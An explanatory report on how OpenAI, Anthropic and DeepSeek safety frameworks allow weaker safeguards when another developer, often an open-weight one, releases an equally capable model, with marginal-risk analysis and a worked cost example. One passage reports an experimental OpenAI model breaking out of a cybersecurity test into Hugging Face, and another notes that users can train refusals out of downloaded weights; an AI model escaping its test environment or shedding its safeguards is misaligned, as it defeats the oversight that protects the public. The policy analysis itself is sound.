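# When another developer's release is used to justify weaker AI safeguards: non-signatory labs and open-weight models

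## Safety frameworks and the developers outside them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous in its models and which protections it will apply once a model has them. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023. Some now allow the company to loosen its protections, or treat a promise as lapsed, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model first. That developer may never have adopted any protections, and its model may be free to download and impossible to recall. The dispute over whether such a release justifies weaker safeguards is about risk and responsibility.

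### How a framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023. Its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), compares twelve published policies, most of which follow the same steps. The company describes a few plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe, most often through biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. For each route it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. It then tests its models, typically before release and again at intervals, and tries to elicit their full abilities, because a weaker test would understate the danger. The safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and protecting the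 model from theft.

Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the High level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only a basic technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Testers can check for this by asking the model laboratory questions and having biologists judge the answers. They can also run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying a High model, and security controls while developing it. The level above High, Critical, is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could produce one from start to finish without human intervention. Critical models require safeguards during development, even if the company plans no release.

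In practice, developers do less than this sequence suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, assesses developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, none of which ran human uplift trials on the flagship model under review. Without those trials, a company has to infer from other tests whether the model would let a novice do more than they otherwise could.

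Most frameworks also cover what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, nine set conditions for holding back a release and eight for halting development. These commitments are hard to keep while rivals continue. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cite conditions that depend on competitors.

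### Absolute and marginal risk

Arguments over those conditions rely on two measures of risk. One is absolute risk, the total chance of severe harm, whoever contributes to it. If ten developers offer models that could help someone make a pathogen, the absolute risk is the chance that anyone causes an outbreak, with or without one of those models.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model or decision adds to what would exist without it. If ten similar models already exist, an eleventh may add very little risk, even though the total is high.

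Every estimate of marginal risk compares the new model with a baseline state of the world. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline, what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot change the comparison. If the baseline is instead whatever anyone can obtain today, each release raises it and makes the same new model look less dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

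### What an open-weight release changes

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to them. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it as they like, including for cyberattacks. People often call these models "open source", but the term is imprecise because the developers seldom publish the training data or the code.

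The developer's monitoring and access limits are not part of the weights, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. A hosted model runs on machines that the company controls, so the company can block a request, close the account behind it, and strengthen weak safeguards after release. A copy on somebody else's hardware sends nothing back to the developer. The download does include any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model, but users can train that out. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, lists the removal of safeguards among the changes that open weights permit. The developer also cannot recall the model if it later proves more dangerous than the tests indicated.

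Open weights have defensive uses too. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried using commercial American models to help investigate, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

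Chinese open-weight models now routinely compete with American ones for customers. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Their share of all use is probably lower, because many customers of the American companies buy from those companies directly. Webster names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as the main challengers, and doubts that Beijing has settled its policy, since Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech.

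### Who has promised what

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed in Seoul, but neither has a policy among the twelve. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

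The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. It is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying it restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). No Chinese company was on the first list, TechInformed reported, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot are still absent.

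The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general, dates from September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. The accord adds no legal requirements. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

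The accord's text had no timetable at first, but some dates followed on December 3, when officials met the signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's list as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list is the same as in September, except that SpaceX appears in place of xAI; Musk heads both. The companies are to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of the accord's four layers is a capability threshold, so a company could apparently honour the accord without having a safety framework in the full sense.

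Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, have signed the Chinese AI industry's own pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute dismissed the commitments signed by DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as "generic". In the newest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA says that this pledge lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

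### How far outside is outside?

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index lets readers compare these signatures with what companies do. A panel of seven outside experts graded the nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. No developer scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the table, 4.3 is an A+.

| Developer | Index score | Published framework (June 2026) | EU Code | White House accord |
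|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | All | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | All | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | All (as Google) | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | None | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | None | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | None | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Safety chapter | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | None | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | All | No |

Whether a developer has signed safety commitments is a poor guide to its safeguards. Mistral has signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU Code but came last in the index, while Meta rejected the Code and came fourth. The lowest scores warrant some caution because the index depends mostly on public information, and its compilers concede that they have trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and xAI did not return the survey that might have filled the gaps.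 Still, a developer deciding how to respond to a rival's model has much the same public information.

"Non-signatory" is therefore a matter of degree, and the label means little unless we also know which safeguards a developer lacks. In June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published framework, though DeepSeek has since issued its own policy. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have frameworks, but METR found no capability thresholds in them. xAI's framework contains numerical thresholds, but the index found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". For someone worried about what xAI's next model might help people do, this may be little better than having no framework.

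A company could also ignore a sound framework, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They found much of the wording too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. But even the highest scores were low, which makes it harder to divide the industry into careful and careless developers, as a company roughly does when it points to another developer's release.

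Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers will probably not keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. If he is right, a company that keeps its safeguards accepts their drawbacks and prevents little harm. But he may be wrong, or right only about some dangers and some users, and a company that drops its safeguards because of this argument could add to the harm. Developers with safeguards have to decide how they should respond when a developer without them releases something equally dangerous.

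## What the clauses say and what sets them off

Under the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a non-signatory developer can change what each company requires of itself. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards after another developer produces a dangerous system without them. Anthropic makes its strongest promises conditional on how its competitors behave. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing models to determine how much checking the new one needs. The policies differ on who has to prove what, and on how far the company may then change its requirements.

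### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

The most explicit relaxation clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework. It covers cases where "another frontier AI model developer" develops or releases a system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, and the system reaches the High or Critical level in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI's ability to improve itself, the three areas OpenAI tracks. OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the baseline risk of severe harm, and that its own safeguards could then do less to reduce the total risk. By severe harm it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

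If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim.

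Another developer would fit the description even if it used its Critical model only internally, although OpenAI would have trouble confirming this from outside. Published weights are much easier to check, because OpenAI could download the model and test it. Under the framework, OpenAI's testers should already consider retraining a model as a misuser might when OpenAI plans to publish its weights, and they could do the same with another developer's model. An open-weight release is therefore probably the event most likely to meet the standard of proof.

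Such a release would also usually lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI relies on monitoring, limiting some access to people it trusts, and refusals that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them) to protect against malicious users. None of these reliably works once people can download the model. Even a conscientious open-weight developer could therefore set off the clause once its model reached the High level.

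In that situation, OpenAI can easily meet the duty to stay more protective than the other developer, since almost any filter is an improvement if the other model has no working protections. How far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards then depends mostly on its own judgment about overall risk, with no figure for what would count as a meaningful increase. Section 4.3 does not say who makes the decision. Under the framework's general rules, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

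The clause is limited by subject, so a dangerous biology model gives OpenAI no grounds for weaker cybersecurity safeguards. Within one area, however, the clause covers protections with different purposes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two dangers from Astra, the first model that the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Attackers could use Astra to break into well-defended systems, or Astra could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. A free model of equal ability would give attackers an alternative, so guarding Astra against them may achieve less, but it would not make Astra less likely to take unauthorised actions. Section 4.3 does not separate these cases, so only the judgment about overall risk would stop OpenAI from relaxing both kinds of protection together.

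The section also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the other developer later adds its own or withdraws its model. This may make little difference if that model has open weights, since nobody can recall the copies, but it could matter a good deal if the model is hosted, because the reason for the adjustment might disappear within weeks.

OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. Fortune (2025) drew attention to the exception, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". This is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, but it does not quite match the wording. The clause can apply when a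 rival has developed a model but not released it, and it permits OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, subject to the conditions above. Elsewhere, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate protections for that level. It is unclear whether a rival's model could also lift the halt, because section 4.3 mentions Critical systems but refers only to the "level of safeguards".

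### The baseline in ordinary decisions

OpenAI can also take other developers into account without using section 4.3. Section 4.2 covers the ordinary decision before a deployment, when the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group looks at the model's abilities, the harms these could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

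Suppose the group finds a biology filter borderline. If a rival's unguarded model of similar ability is already in circulation, the group might conclude that the filter's remaining gaps add little risk and recommend deployment. OpenAI would then have found that its safeguards met the existing requirement, without formally lowering it. It would therefore not need to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, announce an adjustment, or show that it remained more protective than the rival.

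Some publicity would probably follow anyway, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, including any decisive context, although it may redact or summarise this. If an argument about the baseline tipped the decision, it ought to appear there. The framework does not specify how much the baseline should count beside the other factors, so an outsider could not easily predict its effect. Section 4.2 is narrower than section 4.3 in one respect, since it covers only models that others have deployed. Open weights would presumably qualify, because the framework treats releasing weights as a change in how a company deploys a model.

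Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is "net new", meaning that people could not already bring it about. A rival's frontier release does not stop a harm from being new, because the definition compares the harm with what people can do using existing tools and "without access to frontier AI", with the tools of 2021 as an example. The definition is unclear only about older models. A system that has been free to download for several years may no longer be "frontier AI" in any ordinary sense, though the 2021 example suggests that OpenAI does not intend the baseline to move forward as models age.

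A rival's release also mostly can't change the capability thresholds. Besides the 2021 baseline for biology, OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline for its High threshold in AI self-improvement, which a model meets if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. The High threshold for cybersecurity has no date. It applies to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so someone could argue that a new model doesn't meet it if a free model has already removed those bottlenecks. That would be a strained reading, because the definition also lists specific abilities, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

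OpenAI assessed Astra against the abilities listed for the Critical level. Testers found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI classified it on that basis, without reference to competitors' releases. So another developer's model should not change the level an OpenAI model reaches, but it can change the safeguards OpenAI considers necessary at that level.

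### Whether OpenAI's clause still applies

On August 18, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, says the company wants the revised framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. The announcement does not mention marginal risk or other developers' safeguards, so it does not show whether OpenAI will keep section 4.3.

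No replacement appears to have come out by early December. On September 1, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version's Critical threshold to Astra, and it approved the safeguards for release under that version's rule that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update, so section 4.3 still applies to such models.

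A second OpenAI document may limit how much the company could gain from the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code of Practice, applies alongside the Preparedness Framework. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model without further measures if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, and it makes no exception for a rival's release. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable and may draw on information including market analyses and "insights from other deployed models", so a rival's model could still influence the assessment.

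### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic used to have a clause closer to OpenAI's. A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, does not include the footnote. Anthropic now describes its previous policy as a commitment to acceptable absolute risk regardless of what other developers did, which is a little too strong because the footnote allowed an exception.

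Anthropic gave the policy its present structure in a February 2026 rewrite, which it justified as a response to a collective action problem. The policy separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others don't. Appendix A sets out when competitors' conduct will commit Anthropic to doing more.

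One commitment applies if Anthropic is in the lead. If it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Another clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it can.

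The two commitments to delay leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has none. Neither commitment applies, because one requires Anthropic to be in the lead and the other requires all of its competitors to be careful. A weaker promise in the same appendix could still apply. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

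In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement to Appendix A that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. But this is a much weaker commitment than requiring a pause, and an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it.

#### What "highly capable" means

The effect of Appendix A depends on the term "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which has little to do with weapons. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (defined in the policy as within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

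The acceleration test requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, and that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Since the July revision, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

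An open-weight model that helped people make a pathogen, but could not automate AI research, would therefore have no effect on the commitments to delay. Anthropic has a separate plan for that danger, under which it will maintain or improve its existing protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous exchanges), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft. The plan contains no exception for a competitor's release. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic also compares a model's help with a fixed baseline of what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

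Anthropic could still change the plan. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose an amendment, which the board can approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public could see if the plan had been weakened.

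#### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

A competitor's biology model could also affect Anthropic's decisions through the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. In them, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company's own contribution to the total is fairly small.

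Anthropic takes on extra duties if it finds that systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, which it defines as the argument that its own systems pose relatively little risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from open-weight models fit the word "unavoidably" better than risks from a hosted model, which its developer could still fix or remove.

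Anthropic must then compare its models and protections with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This would give readers much more to examine than the simple acknowledgement that section 4.3 requires from OpenAI.

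If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the approval procedure also changes, and the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Normally, Anthropic's own experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval and inform the board and the Trust. The policy does not define "a major role", and the two officials, whose authority the rule limits, are presumably the first to decide whether marginal risk plays one.

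Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits so much that readers could not properly assess its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review of any report. A report that relied on marginal risk to justify a model with dangerous biological abilities would need approval from the board and the Trust, but it could go without an outside review if the Trust did not request one.

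The procedure sets no minimum level of protection. Unlike OpenAI under section 4.3, Anthropic does not have to remain safer than the competitor it points to or find that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. It has to make a fuller case and persuade more people. How much protection this provides depends heavily on whether the board and the Trust would ever refuse.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

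DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, also has a policy that ties its requirements to other developers' models. On December 3, 2026, it posted a summary of its rules for managing systemic risks. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported that the company remains committed to open weights but now sets conditions for its most advanced models (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, roughly "DeepSeek states for the first time when it will not open-source", 2026).

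DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each area separately. A model that is ordinary at biology could therefore still face the strictest rules because of its hacking ability.

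L1 covers models that score below the strongest existing open-weight model on the relevant benchmarks. DeepSeek may publish their weights after a routine assessment. L2 covers models that match or beat the strongest open-weight model but remain below the frontier, and DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis" before deciding whether to release them. L3 covers models that match or beat the frontier reference model. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if the analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the red lines by a sufficient margin, which the company must document internally.

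The five red lines across the four areas come from a risk framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They take account of where people would use the model, who might pose a threat, and what the model would enable that person or group to do, so the red-line analysis is closer to a test of absolute risk. The levels, which are relative, determine whether a model has to undergo that analysis.

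Another developer's release can change the level assigned to a DeepSeek model. Suppose, using invented scores, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a biology benchmark and the frontier model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only a routine assessment. DeepSeek's model is as dangerous as before, and DeepSeek has not had to determine that the other company's release was safe.

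The release of a model with strong safeguards can also loosen the rules. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 is at L3, but it would drop to L2 if a closed American model scored 90. DeepSeek would still have to do the red-line analysis, but it would no longer face the explicit ban on publishing without a proven safety margin. This is an odd response to risk, because the American model might have strong safeguards that DeepSeek's downloadable model could not have. Neither 观察者网 nor TechNode mentions an exception for such cases.

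DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the safeguards of its website and paid service, which gives a more realistic picture of misuse than testing the guarded service would. This demanding practice is some evidence that its policy doesn't simply follow the market. But DeepSeek keeps the record of an L3 model's safety margin internal, so outsiders may be unable to check how it used the results. An ethics committee of at least seven people from across the company oversees the policy and may invite outside experts when necessary.

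It is unclear whether DeepSeek considers itself bound by any of this. On December 4, 观察者网 found that the document was no longer on the company's website, and relied on copies that users had saved. The outlet gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek might have withdrawn the policy or taken it down to correct it.

### The provisions compared

| Provision | Who can set it off | What the other developer must have done | Who confirms it | What may be looser | What minimum remains |
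|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Any other frontier developer | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards in the same area | More protection than the other developer offers; no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Any other developer | Deployed a model past one of the thresholds | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The judgment of which safeguards are sufficient | Safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
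| Anthropic, Appendix A | Any competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Given too little evidence of strong safety measures | Anthropic | The duty to delay until risk is contained | Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on competitors |
| Anthropic, marginal-risk argument | Developers of other AI systems | Created risks that Anthropic considers unavoidable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the argument plays a major role | The case for going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Published reasons, but no set level of protection |
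| DeepSeek, L1 to L3 | Whoever has the strongest open-weight or frontier model | Produced a model that outscores DeepSeek's | DeepSeek | The analysis and proof needed before releasing weights | Routine assessment at L1; red-line analysis at L2 and L3 |

In every row, the company that would benefit from a looser rule also decides whether the facts justify it. Only Anthropic requires consent from a body outside its management, and only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk.

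The effect of missing evidence varies more. Under section 4.3, OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that another developer has a dangerous system without comparable protection. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Secrecy by another developer therefore makes it harder for OpenAI to justify weakening its safeguards, but it can also prevent Anthropic's commitment from ever taking effect. This could happen often, because some developers disclose very little.

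None of the provisions excludes non-signatory developers. OpenAI requires only that the other company be a "frontier" developer, a term that section 4.3 does not define, and its clause is specifically about companies without comparable safeguards. Anthropic refers to competitors regardless of what they have signed. None of the three companies excludes open weights either, and DeepSeek uses the strongest open-weight model to separate its first two levels.

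In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that a developer at the threshold for automated research should protect its weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, but that developers within such a regime need not treat one another as threats. A capable non-signatory would therefore be a reason for stronger security under these recommendations, while under Appendix A it could release Anthropic from its duty to wait.

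## The case for relaxing once others have released

Defenders of relaxation clauses start from the premise that a safeguard is valuable only to the extent that it prevents harm. If someone planning an attack is refused but can get the same answer from a free model, the refusal protects nobody and still burdens the company and its honest users. Some defenders add that a careful company that holds back alone will lose its influence over the rest of the industry.

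Safeguards hinder some legitimate users. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety measures can make some research impossible, and mentions a team that needed an unfiltered model to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Security staff lose time too, as Hugging Face's did when commercial models would not analyse some of the malicious code from a break-in at the company.

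Safeguards take up staff time as well as reducing sales. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes the work Anthropic did to make its biology filters hard to jailbreak. Engineers had to build the filters into the live service and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, judged applications for exemptions, and worked with outside platforms to run the same filters. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of that policy, is unsure whether the work was worth it.

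He wants companies to get the most risk reduction they can "per unit of business pain", though he says he does not value business goals for their own sake. He worries that burdensome measures with small benefits take safety staff away from better work, tempt employees to satisfy only the letter of a rule, and turn people against safety policies in general. This is probably the most attractive form of the argument, because it treats relaxation as a way to move effort from a safeguard that has stopped helping to one that still does.

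However, an open release also means that the company's refusals do less damage to legitimate work, because a researcher it refuses can now use the free model, as Hugging Face did. The company probably loses more business, though, because frustrated customers have somewhere else to go.

### The marginal-risk method

To find out how much a safeguard still prevents, a company has to estimate what its model would add to the help attackers already have. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for such estimates, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

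1. Name the threat, including how someone would carry it out and who they are, since a lone hacker has different means from a state.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, either by making a new harm possible or by overwhelming those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the models themselves.
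6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had such tools, some of them free, and defenders could use them too. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Those assumptions would need checking again now that OpenAI's Astra can turn unknown flaws in a hardened browser into working attacks.

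Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people, judging the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the adapted model on a laptop or even a phone. A new model's contribution is therefore small only if attackers have another means that is about as good and about as easy to use.

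Kapoor and colleagues were asking what open models add to a world that has closed models and search engines. A company that wants to relax its safeguards asks the reverse, namely what its own model would add, without safeguards, to a world that already has the open one. The method can address this question because assessors may choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that it is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and covers only known dangers.

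The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in July 2024, when it advised the White House on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from smaller models and other technologies such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition resembles the reasoning behind relaxation clauses, because each open release makes it harder to argue that the next one adds risk.

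In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them, partly because the evidence was weak. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of a model's performance.

NTIA wanted to avoid imposing stricter rules on open models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that the existence of equally dangerous systems does not justify releasing an unsafe open model, and said that open and closed models both carry risks that need managing.

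### How much value a safeguard keeps

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument can establish. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Of these, 0.1% succeed without AI, 0.5% succeed with a free open model, and 0.6% would succeed with the company's own model if it had no safeguards. Assume the company's safeguards work perfectly and every attacker uses the best tool available.

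| | Successes a year, company's model guarded | Successes a year, company's model unguarded | Successes the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open release | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| After the open release | 5 | 6 | 1 |

After the open release, blocked attackers switch to the open model and do almost as well, so the value of the safeguards falls by 80%. In general, the share of the value that remains after a release is (*c* − *o*) / (*c* − *b*), where *c* is the success rate with the company's unguarded model, *o* the rate with the open model and *b* the rate without AI. Here that is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. The share is the same if the safeguards stop only half of the attackers, since they would then prevent 2.5 successes before the release and 0.5 after it. The share falls to zero only if the open model is as useful as the company's.

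Whether the company should drop the safeguards depends on what they cost. If one successful attack does harm *H*, the safeguards are worth keeping if they cost less than 5*H* a year before the release, or less than *H* a year after it. The release therefore changes the right decision only if the cost is between *H* and 5*H* a year. For a harm of $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe, dropping the safeguards after the release would make sense only if they cost more than $200 billion a year. With ten attackers a year instead of 1,000, the safeguards would prevent one success a century after the release, and the break-even cost would be $2 billion a year. The argument for dropping them is therefore much stronger when few people attempt the attack or when each success does limited damage.

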